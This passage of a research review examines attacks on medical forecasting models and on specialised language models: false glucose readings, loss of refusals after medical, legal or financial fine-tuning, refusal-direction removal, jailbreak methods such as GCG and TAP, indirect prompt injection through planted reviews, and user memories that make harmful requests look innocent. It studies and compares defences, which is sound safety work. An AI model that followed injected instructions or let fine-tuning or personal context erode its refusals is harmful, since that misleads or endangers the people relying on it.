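When Han and colleagues attacked ECG classifiers, specialists agreed that the altered recordings still showed the original rhythm. The false glucose readings, however, do not keep their original meaning. Moving a reading from 90 to at least 180 is more like replacing a normal heartbeat with a diseased one.

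The variation between patients could also come from forecasts that are entirely reasonable. Suppose a model expects glucose to drift back towards the patient's usual level $m$, so that after a reading $x$ it forecasts

$$m + 0.8\,(x - m)$$

With a model trained on a patient who is usually at 110, a false reading of 190 gives a forecast of 174, which is below the after-meal limit of 180. For a patient who is usually at 160, the same reading gives 184, and the attack succeeds. A general model based on a usual level of 135 would forecast 179 for both, just under the limit. Here, personal training has made the attack harder on the first patient and easier on the second, because each model has learned what is normal for its patient.

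A better measure of fragility would be how far the forecast moves for each mg/dL of change in the readings. This ratio is 1 for the simple forecaster above. If a change of 5 mg/dL moved another model's forecast by 60 mg/dL, most people would call that model fragile, because no real change of that size should have such an effect. A low ratio is also a problem, because a model that barely responds to its sensor will miss real rises in glucose.

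The speed of the change also matters. A jump from 90 to 200 between two readings is much faster than glucose normally rises, and a good model might reasonably discount it. Elnawawy and colleagues describe limits that keep each reading at a plausible level, but do not mention a limit on how quickly readings may change.

An unnecessary dose of insulin harms the patient just as much whether the model was fragile or responded sensibly to false data, but the distinction matters for choosing a defence. Making a model less sensitive to small changes would do little against an attacker who can replace the readings outright. Securing the Bluetooth link or detecting false readings is more promising.

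### Risk profiling

The same research group took the second approach in *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). They left the forecasting model unchanged and placed an anomaly detector in front of it. The detector learns what ordinary readings look like and flags unusual ones. Developers usually train such a detector on data from all patients, but the team proposed using only data from the patients who had proved hardest to attack.

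To find these patients, they extended the URET attack to six more people, making 12 in all, and scored the attack's effect at each moment $t$:

$$R_t = S\,(y_t - f_t)^2$$

$y_t$ is the forecast without an attack, $f_t$ is the forecast with one, and $S$ weights the error by how dangerous it is. The weight is 64 for mistaking low glucose for high and 32 for mistaking normal for high. An attack that moves a forecast from 90 to 210 therefore scores $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$, and one that moves it from 65 to 185 scores twice as much. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to specialists, and they list this as a threat to the validity of the results.

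They then grouped the patients by how their scores varied over time. Three of the 12 formed the "less vulnerable" group, and two of them had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings. This may explain why a detector trained on all the patients misses some attacks. If many patients in the training data often have high glucose, a false high reading looks ordinary.

The team trained three kinds of detector and tested them on all 12 patients. kNN compares a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, a one-class SVM draws a boundary around ordinary readings, and MAD-GAN uses a pair of neural networks to model how readings change over time. The table compares training on the three less vulnerable patients with training on all 12. Recall is the share of false readings that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The changes are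 relative, so a 27.5% increase would raise recall from 0.60 to about 0.77.

| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | None (already 100%) | None |

The kNN and one-class SVM detectors had lower recall when trained on three randomly drawn patients than when trained on the chosen three, so using less data was not enough by itself. But three patients are a small sample to generalise from, and the team used the same attack to choose the patients and test the detectors.

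### ROAST

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more attacks and adds two large collections of hospital records, one for predicting death and one for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The attacker falsified pacemaker rates in the first and heart rates in the second. Besides URET, the team used FGSM, PGD and another white-box attack, Carlini–Wagner, which looks for a small change that still causes a large error.

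ROAST also adds altered readings from the less vulnerable patients to the detector's training data. A detector trained on unaltered data from only a few people can learn too narrow a range of normal readings and raise too many false alarms. The added examples are meant to widen that range.

ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against URET and 3.93% against FGSM, compared with training on everyone's unaltered data. The URET average depends heavily on the result for one-class SVM on the mortality data, where recall rose 89.8%, the largest gain among nine combinations of dataset and detector. If 16.2% is a simple average of the nine, the other eight gained about 7% on average.

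The clearest drawback was in false alarms. Under FGSM, the precision of kNN fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so the share of its alarms that were false rose from about 40% to 61%. The precision of one-class SVM stayed at about 0.54 and that of MAD-GAN at almost 1. Patients would also face many alarms to begin with, because the team set the expected share of anomalies in the training readings to half for every detector except MAD-GAN, four of the five. A detector trained this way on only unaltered data would flag roughly half of such readings, or 144 a day from a sensor that reports every five minutes.

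Training the detectors took 88.3% less time on average, but this excludes the time needed to find the less vulnerable patients. On the glucose data, simulating the attack took about 1,526 seconds per patient, or just over five hours for all 12. The shorter training saved about 29 minutes for one-class SVM and MAD-GAN together, so a developer would need to retrain both detectors about ten times to make up for the time spent simulating the attack.

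Elnawawy and colleagues found that such a detector also did better on average for the more vulnerable patients, even though it never trained on them. Across all datasets, attacks and detectors, recall for these patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 for the less vulnerable ones. The choice of patients also carried over between attacks, with an average recall of 0.71 when the team chose patients using one attack and tested with another, compared with 0.73 when both attacks were the same. Against PGD, however, ROAST did slightly worse than training on everyone's unaltered and altered data, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.65.

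The 2025 score measures vulnerability by how far the attack moves the forecast, whereas ROAST measures it by how far the attack moves the reading. These measures can give different results, because a fragile model may need only a small change in its input to produce a large change in its forecast. With FGSM and a fixed budget of 20 mg/dL, the attack would move nearly every reading by the same amount, unless a gradient is zero or a limit on plausible values restricts the change. ROAST's score, as published, would then barely distinguish between patients. However, the team reports that two members of the low-scoring group had comparatively low URET success rates, which gives some support for the grouping on the glucose data.

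None of the simulated attackers knew a detector was present. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew could choose false readings that change the forecast but still look ordinary, and they leave testing this to future work.

### Training on fewer people without personalising

Risk profiling and ROAST narrow the population that a detector learns from, but they do not fit the detector to its user. In the glucose study, the detector learns what is "normal" for all 12 patients from the data of three, so the other nine rely on a detector trained on none of their readings. If a false reading gets past the detector, the forecasting model is as easy to fool as before.

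The results give some reason to doubt that a personalised detector, trained on the wearer's own readings, would help everyone. If a patient's glucose is often high, false high readings would resemble the patient's own history. The detector might then miss more of them than one trained on people with steadier glucose, though neither study tested this.

ROAST's experiments use global forecasting models, which Elnawawy and colleagues say are more affected by evasion attacks than personalised ones. They cite *Global Deep Forecasting with Patient-Specific Pharmacokinetics* for this, but that paper compares the two kinds of model on ordinary forecasting error, without attacks. When the models used recorded insulin and carbohydrates, the global model had an average error of 8.87, compared with 10.32 for the single-patient models, and it did better for each of the 12 patients.

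The ROAST paper also charts URET's success against each of the 12 glucose patients. If these results all came from one global model, setting them beside the earlier results for personalised models would provide much of the missing patient-by-patient comparison. But the chart's caption does not identify the model, and Elnawawy and colleagues plan to test ROAST on personalised models later.

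## Language models specialised for medicine, law and finance

A heart monitor or a glucose model fails by giving a wrong reading. A language model can also fail by answering a request it should have refused, such as one for help hiding a conflict of interest from clients. Developers train general chat models to refuse such requests. If a hospital or law firm then fine-tunes one of these models on texts from its own field, the model may stop refusing some of them, even when the texts are harmless.

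### How harmless texts can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the new training set more probable. A set of exam questions and case notes usually contains no harmful requests or refusals, so the training does not penalise changes that make the model less likely to refuse. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that researchers have found that models refuse harmful requests less often after training on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and after being adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

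The same paper cites an analysis that found safety training mainly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. If a model opens with a direct answer instead of an apology, it will probably go on to answer rather than refuse. Texts from specialist fields mostly open with the answer, so training on them could plausibly change how a model begins its responses without changing much else.

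How many refusals a model loses in fine-tuning depends on both the model and the training data. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.2-3B still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on school maths problems, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca's general instructions. Both datasets were harmless, and the training recipe was the same. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, lost a substantial share of its refusals after training on the maths problems. So if refusals fall after medical fine-tuning, the medical content may not be the cause.

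### What happens inside the model

At each layer, a network represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusals to one direction in these activations. Researchers find candidates for this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Adding the chosen direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing the direction makes the model answer harmful ones.

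In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how medical fine-tuning affects this signal. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with a public medical version, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the medical model, the two kinds of prompt were harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. The layer they examined also added about a quarter less of the signal for harmful prompts. That layer's own weights explained almost none of the loss, so the weakening must have started in earlier layers.

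Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning makes models less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings and the curvature of the loss surface. It proposes instead that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an internal routing mechanism that produces refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the problem, because the refusal directions shift during training. But it reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, and harmless medical, legal or financial texts may have a different effect.

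### JMedEthicBench

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models with Japanese conversations about medical ethics. The team started from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, on matters such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Five language models each wrote ten harmful requests per guideline. The researchers kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of five other models refused, and used language models to turn them into more than 50,000 conversations.

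The test set has 2,345 conversations, each with three user messages. Every model received the same messages, so the test inputs cannot explain differences between models. The messages did not adapt to the model under test, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often than these results suggest.

Each answer's score is the average of ratings by two language models, on a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). A score of 1 or 2 means the model did not refuse at all and gave dangerous or unethical content. Across all models, the median score fell from about 9.5 after the first message to 6.5 after the second and 5.5 after the third. By then, three of the medical models were below 4.0.

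The most useful results concern II-Medical, a pair of medical models whose developer fine-tuned them from Qwen3, a family of general models:

| Size (parameters) | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The larger model lost more points partly because it started with a higher score. The lowest possible score is 1, so the smaller model lost 24% of the points it could lose, and the larger one lost 29%.

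Three people also scored 327 of the answers, and the language-model judges' scores differed from theirs by 1.51 points on average, which is about as large as the drops in the table. Each model's average covers 7,035 answers, so random errors should mostly cancel out. A consistent bias would not, for example if the judges were always harsher on II-Medical's way of writing.

### Why matched pairs are better evidence

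The six medical models in the study averaged 5.09, while its 16 general models averaged about 7.3. This 2.2-point gap is twice the fall in the smaller matched pair. Much of the gap comes from the Claude and GPT models, which averaged about 8.8 and have no medical version in the test. The two Gemini models averaged only 5.66. A comparison of unrelated models therefore depends heavily on which general models a study includes.

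The two models in a matched pair have the same size, design and original training, so the difference between them must come from what the developer did afterwards. The medical content is only one possible cause. II-Medical's developer describes it as a reasoning model, and learning to reason at length may have weakened its refusals more than the medical content did. To isolate the effect of the medical content, a study would need a third model, fine-tuned in the same way on an equal amount of non-medical text. Both pairs also come from one developer, so they test similar methods.

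The choice of requests might have favoured Qwen3. A larger Qwen3 model was one of the five whose refusals determined which requests to keep, and other Qwen3 models may refuse the same requests. A fine-tuned version could lose that advantage without becoming less safe in general. The effect is probably small, since the Qwen models scored only 0.10 points above three general models from families not used in the selection.

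Language is a more serious complication, because II-Medical's fine-tuning may have weakened its Japanese if the training texts were mostly English. The scoring guide rewards good answers as well as refusals, and the top scores require "sophisticated, actionable solutions" to an ethical problem. A model that refused just as often as another model but explained itself poorly in Japanese would therefore score lower.

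Liu and colleagues tested the six medical models in English to check whether poor Japanese explained their low scores. They counted a conversation as passed if all three answers scored above 2. The pass rate fell from 14.7% in Japanese to 8.0% in English for the smaller II-Medical model, and from 16.9% to 8.0% for the larger one. The other four also did worse in English, so poor Japanese can't be the only reason for the medical models' low scores.

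But the team did not test the Qwen3 models in English, so the size of the matched gap in English is unknown. If the English conversations are harder, the Qwen3 models' scores might have fallen just as much. Tuning in another language could still account for part of the 1.10 and 1.55 points.

Liu and colleagues also don't report how often each model refuses the original one-message requests. II-Medical may have lost the ability to refuse direct requests, or it may refuse them as often as Qwen3 but comply more easily over a conversation.

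### TRIDENT

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance as well as medicine. Its benchmark has 2,635 harmful requests: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. A professional who complied with any of them would break a rule of the CFA Institute, the American Bar Association or the American Medical Association. Language models drafted the requests, and the team kept only those that three reviewers trained in the field unanimously judged to be violations.

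The 19 models received the requests with no attack added, so TRIDENT measures ordinary refusals, the counterpart of clean accuracy. It gives little evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker. Two language models rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), so lower scores are better. The study averages three runs and shows the results in a chart, without exact figures.

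Two proprietary general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused most reliably. Open general models such as Qwen3-235B and Mixtral often refused weakly or partly complied. The specialised models varied a good deal. Two legal models, DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B-Instruct, and a financial one, FS-LLaMA, had some of the worst scores, while AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca did relatively well.

None of the nine specialised models is compared with the general model it was built from. Some may have started from a model that had never learned to refuse requests, in which case training on medicine, law or finance could not have removed any refusals. DISC-LawLLM was also trained mainly on Chinese texts and tested with translated requests.

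Hui and colleagues tested each specialised model only in its own field. They suggest that legal models treat unethical requests as difficult questions from clients and offer workarounds. If so, a legal model should still refuse harmful medical requests, where its habits as a legal adviser don't apply. If it had stopped refusing harmful requests altogether, it would do badly in all three fields. Testing every specialised model on all 2,635 requests would help distinguish these two explanations.

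TRIDENT also includes two versions of Llama Guard, a filter that checks the messages other models receive and send. The newer version came close to GPT-4o, and Hui and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training can work even in small models. But a filter's good score doesn't show that a legal or medical assistant could refuse as reliably while still doing its job.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

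Chhabra and colleagues propose a repair called SPECTRA, which needs no further training. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and edits the weights in one layer of the fine-tuned model. If $h$ is the output of one of the edited weight matrices before the repair, the output afterwards is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

$\Pi$ keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, and $r^{\top}\Pi h$ measures how much refusal signal that part still contains. The repair adds more of this signal, and $\alpha$ controls how much. A harmless prompt should produce little of the signal, so its answer should hardly change. Because SPECTRA amplifies a weakened signal, it could do little for a model that had lost the signal entirely.

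The original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's. In a preliminary test on the medical Llama-2 model, a simpler version of the repair cut the success rate of GCG, a white-box attack, from 31% to 4% with the original model's direction but only to 25% with the fine-tuned model's.

The team tested SPECTRA on five public models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the repair, as a share of all requests in that test. GPTFuzz and TAP are black-box attacks.

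| Fine-tuned model | General requests, no attack | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Requests from the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 9% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 8% | 28% → 0% | 8% → 7% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 69% → 7% | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5% |
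| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 65% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 72% → 7% |

The first figure in each cell, which the paper labels "BASE", is for the fine-tuned model before repair. Chhabra and colleagues give no rates for the original Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models, so the table shows how vulnerable these specialised models were, but not how much of that vulnerability came from fine-tuning.

Four of the five models refused almost every general harmful request when no attack was added, but they complied with 8% to 29% of harmful requests from their own field. A developer who tested them only on general requests would have thought them safe. The financial Llama-2 model did best in its own field, which is consistent with TRIDENT's relatively good result for a financial model from the same developers.

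SPECTRA worked much better on Gemma-2 than on Llama-2. After the repair, GCG still succeeded 43% of the time against the legal Llama-2 model and 47% against the financial one. In the financial model's own field, the improvement from 8% to 7% is a difference of two requests out of 142.

The team recomputed the GCG attack for the repaired models, which makes those results more convincing. However, they estimated the refusal direction partly from AdvBench, which also supplied the 100 general requests, and do not mention keeping the two sets separate. The field-specific results don't have this problem.

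The models lost little of their professional knowledge in the repair. Both medical models scored exactly the same as before on two sets of medical questions. On a finance test, the Llama-2 model's score rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and the Gemma-2 model's fell from 68.0% to 66.7%. The largest loss in general skills was 5 points, for the financial Gemma-2 model on a set of yes-or-no questions. That model's refusal rate on 1,000 harmless instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points, and the other four models' rates changed by less than a point.

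Results were less consistent in longer conversations. The financial Gemma-2 model's score for remembering instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical Gemma-2 model's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues see no clear trend and note that all the models did poorly on this test to begin with. They didn't test attacks spread over several messages, like those in JMedEthicBench.

### Where refusals survived or improved

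*PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that field-specific safety training can help. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow written safety policies for medicine, law and finance. This produced the lowest harmfulness of the methods compared on two legal benchmarks, including TRIDENT's, and similar results in finance. The trained model answered 57% of medical exam questions correctly, close to the original model's 59%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 46%. But PolicyAlign taught a general model each field's safety rules, not its subject matter, so these results don't show whether the refusals would survive later training on medical texts.

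Specialisation does not always have a large effect. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on texts from healthcare, law and finance, then gave them 200 harmful requests without using any adversarial attack. Among the models that had already received safety training, compliance rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. These results compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, so they deserve more weight than TRIDENT's comparisons between unrelated models.

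Paramkusham also tried mixing safety examples into the field texts, and this raised compliance by 9.6 points on average instead of lowering it. The comparison is not quite fair, because in law and finance the models with safety examples also trained on more than four times as many field texts as the ordinary fine-tuned ones. The safety examples were answers that human raters had preferred, which aren't necessarily refusals.

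The largest set of matched pairs is in Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They had 72 language models control a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions. They compared the 14 medical models in the group with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Among open models, size and release date mattered most for safety.

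The 72 models include some from 2026, such as GPT-5.4, but the medical ones come from older families (Llama 3 and 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3), so the effect of field-specific training on the newest models is still largely unknown. Size alone does not reliably protect a model. In JMedEthicBench, the medical model MedGemma passed 35% of Japanese conversations at 27 billion parameters and 26% at 4 billion, but both sizes passed about 16% in English.

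### Refusal or inability?

A model that is too weak to carry out a harmful request may seem to resist it, just as a poor classifier has few correct answers for an attacker to change. The share of requests that end in real harmful help is

$$(1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{success rate when the model tries}$$

Suppose a general model refuses 60% of harmful requests and gives usable help with 90% of the rest. A small legal model refuses only 20% but gives usable help with 30% of the rest. The general model then gives usable help with 36% of all harmful requests and the legal model with 24%, so the legal model looks safer although it refuses far less often. If its developer improved the model's legal knowledge, that apparent safety would disappear.

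Specialisation can also increase harm even if the model refuses just as often. If a medical model still refuses 60% of harmful requests, but medical training raises its success on the rest from 50% to 75%, the share of requests that get harmful help rises from 20% to 30%.

The simplest way to separate refusal from harmfulness is to score each one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* scores each answer on whether it contains a refusal phrase and on whether its content is harmful. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) adds labels for unclear answers and meaningless repetition. Answers with these labels stay in the denominator but count as neither refusal nor compliance, so the refusal and compliance rates need not add up to 100%.

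*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some answers in which models say they lack the tools for a task and also call it harmful. Other answers barely count as refusals, because the models say they lack the tools but explain how someone else could do the task.

Another approach is to measure a model's ability directly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks developers to test both a version of each model that refuses nothing and the finished version. For a specialised model, the first test would show how much harmful help it could give, and comparing the two results would show how much of that help its refusals prevent.

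*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything passes every safety measure. To account for this, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. The difference can reveal a model that refuses indiscriminately, but not one that tries to help and fails.

The main studies of specialised models would treat a failed attempt at a harmful task in different ways:

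| Study | How a useless answer without a refusal would probably count | Test on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Lower score, because the guide also rewards quality | 287 medical exam questions |
| Hui and colleagues | Somewhere between refusal and full compliance | 2,000 exam-style questions per field |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Unclear | 1,000 general instructions |
| Nakao and Takemoto | Safe, unless the judge finds a breach of medical ethics | 270 harmless versions of the same instructions |
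| Paramkusham | Successful attack | Factual questions, scored for truth |

Chhabra and colleagues' paper describes two ways of scoring attacks, so it is unclear whether nonsensical answers count as successes in their results. The first treats any answer that shows no sign of refusal as a success, which would include nonsense. The second uses a classifier to sort answers into refusals and successful attacks, and the classifier may well put nonsense among the refusals.

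Low ability probably makes the medical models look less safe in JMedEthicBench, though it usually makes models look safer. Liu and colleagues found that the medical models also did worse on the medical exam than general models of similar size, so some of the points they lost on safety may reflect poor answers rather than harmful ones. The pass rate is less sensitive to answer quality, because an answer fails only if it scores 2 or less, but the paper gives exact pass rates only for the medical models.

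Automated scoring can mistake refusals for compliance. Paramkusham's program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" near the start of each answer, but at first it did not recognise the curved apostrophes that Llama 3.2 1B used. It therefore counted many of that model's refusals as compliance, which inflated the attack success rate several-fold and made the model's safety appear to have collapsed.

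## Language models limited to one task or adapted to one user

A shop can use a language model to summarise each product's customer reviews. Its program sends the model an instruction to summarise, followed by the reviews. A competitor could attack this system through indirect prompt injection, by posting a review that contains another instruction, such as one to call the product terrible. The model may then follow that instruction and ignore the genuine reviews.

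*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to two causes. The developer's instruction and the outsider's data reach the model through the same channel, so the model can confuse them. Developers have also trained most chat models to follow instructions, and the models may follow them wherever they appear. This "instruction tuning" starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Piet and colleagues reasoned that a base model trained directly for one task would treat an instruction in a review as more text to summarise.

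### Jatmo

Their method has three steps:

1. The developer collects inputs for the task, such as sets of product reviews.
2. A general model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives the instruction with each input and writes the output. This is safe because no attacker controls these inputs.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the inputs and outputs, leaving out the instruction.

The finished model receives only data and always performs the same task. Piet and colleagues used 400 training inputs per task, though ten were enough for summarising reviews. If a developer has only one real input, GPT-4 can generate the rest, and models trained this way kept 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality.

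The team built models for seven tasks: summarising code, reviews and news, translating English into French, judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments, and rating how similar two sentences are. They tried 13 injections on each task, placing them at the start, middle or end of the input. An attack counted as successful only if the model's whole output was the word the attacker wanted.

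The most effective injection for each task succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo an average of 97% of the time when placed at the start or end of the input, and 67% of the time when placed in the middle. No injection succeeded more than 2% of the time against the Jatmo models, wherever it was placed. The Jatmo models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, so poor task performance doesn't explain their resistance. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the summaries and translations, which may have favoured models trained to imitate it, but the other three tasks had independent correct answers and gave similar results.

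The choice of attacks probably made Jatmo look more robust than it is. Ten of the 13 injections were the ones that had worked best against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the Jatmo models faced something closer to a transfer attack than a direct one. The strict definition of success had less effect on the results, since the team found only four partial successes when they read the outputs from 3,900 attacks on the news model.

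Piet and colleagues also designed Jatmo to stop only one kind of attack, so someone might still fool a sentiment model by rewording a review. A false review that contains no instructions can also make a summary misleading.

### Stronger attacks and later defences

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the method with a modified version of HouYi, a framework for generating many variants of an injection. Suri and McCrae trained three base models to summarise reviews of beauty products and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data. They used injections in 72 attempts to make the model add a particular word to its summary and 72 to make it give the current date.

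| Model | Followed instructions before task training? | Added the word | Gave the date | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | No | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | No | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | No | 26.4% | 23.6% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same task training as the other models and still followed every injection. Training for one task is therefore not enough to protect a model that has already learned to follow instructions, as Piet and colleagues had predicted. Some injections also worked on the base models. Suri and McCrae suggest that these models had partly learned to follow instructions from tutorials and programming forums in their original training text. Starting from a base model may therefore reduce the tendency to follow instructions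 without removing it.

Differences in summary quality complicate the comparison, because the models that wrote the best summaries were also the easiest to attack, and a model that summarises badly may be equally bad at doing what the attacker wants. The overlap score probably exaggerates the quality gap, since GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries used for training. A cleaner test would instruction-tune one of two copies of a base model, train both for the same task, and attack them once their summaries were equally good.

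A separate model for every instruction is impractical for an assistant that does many jobs. Several researchers who worked on Jatmo have since worked on general models that distinguish instructions from data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues) separates the two in the model's input. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025) present this approach alongside a method that trains a model to prefer some answers over others, in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)*. Models of this kind can still follow instructions, so their safety depends on how reliably they ignore the ones in the data.

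### Telling a general model to stay on one subject

Many developers instruct a general model to refuse anything outside its job. The model can still do other tasks, and only the instruction stops it from doing them. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared such instructions with several kinds of extra training on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model. In one test the model was supposed to accept only language tasks, such as summarising, and in the other only mathematics and program execution.

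The table gives the share of requests each version refused, first for the language-only model and then for the mathematics-and-programs model. Every version also received the written instruction.

| Restriction | Permitted requests | Forbidden requests of kinds used in training | Forbidden requests of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10%, 16% | 70%, 33% | 42%, 28% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refusals | 1%, 0% | 95%, 99% | 28%, 52% |
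| Circuit breakers | 10%, 16% | 100%, 100% | 79%, 96% |
| Separate classifier | 19%, 4% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 93% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of forbidden requests, so it often produces gibberish instead of an answer. The classifier uses the model's internal activations to accept or reject the request.

With the instruction alone, many forbidden requests got through. Fine-tuning almost solved the problem for familiar kinds of request, but the language-only model refused unfamiliar kinds less often after fine-tuning (28%) than with just the instruction (42%). It was trained to refuse only two kinds of request, while the other model was trained to refuse six. In separate tests, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked much better when the forbidden examples were more varied.

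Yunis and colleagues then tried seven ways of getting round the restrictions. The instruction and ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, while circuit breakers and the classifier resisted these attacks better. Fine-tuning may have done worse than circuit breakers because it changed the model's internal processing only near the end of a prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed it throughout. Yunis and colleagues conclude that no method was "even close to perfect". They show the rates only in charts, and the most powerful attack used just ten requests per dataset.

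*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) also found that chat models were poor at keeping to a set topic, and that fine-tuning on a small set of conversations that included distracting requests helped. Its human-annotated test was small and covered only banking.

These results don't show whether removing an ability is safer than forbidding its use. Yunis and colleagues started only from models that already followed instructions, and they counted answers to off-topic requests rather than injections hidden in data. The nearest direct comparison is in *Jatmo*, where attacks succeeded on average 87% of the time against the general model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and less than 0.5% of the time against the single-task models. But the general and single-task models had different base models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was told to do a task but not explicitly told to refuse everything else, as the models were in Yunis and colleagues'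 work.

### Assistants that know their user

Many assistants adapt to a user by storing notes about them and adding some of those notes to later prompts. The model's parameters don't change, so it is still a general model with personal context, rather than a personalised model like the fine-tuned heart monitor. The experiments below all use this method, so they don't test models fine-tuned on one person's data.

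Personal context could help a model recognise danger. A strict fasting plan may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *PSG-Agent* (2025) builds a test in which the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the user's profile. So far, models seem to make little use of such information. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that the models it tested generally failed to adjust to what was safe for a particular user. Asking them to reason step by step helped, but most still performed too poorly for real use.

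The same context can also make a harmful request look innocent. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, describe a model that mistook a malicious request for a question about campfires because it had notes about the user going hiking. They gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memory. The memories came from harmless conversations with ten fictional users, and each of five memory systems added three memories to the prompt. The table shows the share of all requests that produced a harmful answer.

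| Model | Without memory | With memory (lowest and highest of five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The paper describes these as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, or 3.7 and 21.9 percentage points. The average rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. In another test with GPT-4o, the team added conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request, so the longer prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

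Nobody had tampered with these memories, but an attacker could exploit the effect by imitating a plausible user. When Guo and colleagues reworded the harmful requests to fit each user's life, Qwen3-235B with memory gave harmful answers much more often than it had in the main test. Without memory, the rewording made little difference.

A reminder not to let personal information excuse a harmful request lowered the rate for GPT-4o mini from 28–30% to 19–24%, depending on the memory system. With two of the three systems, this was below the 23.1% rate without memory. The reminder might have made the model more cautious even without memories, but the team did not test this. The reminder also lowered one system's score for remembering past conversations by about a fifth.

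### When a profile makes a model more cautious

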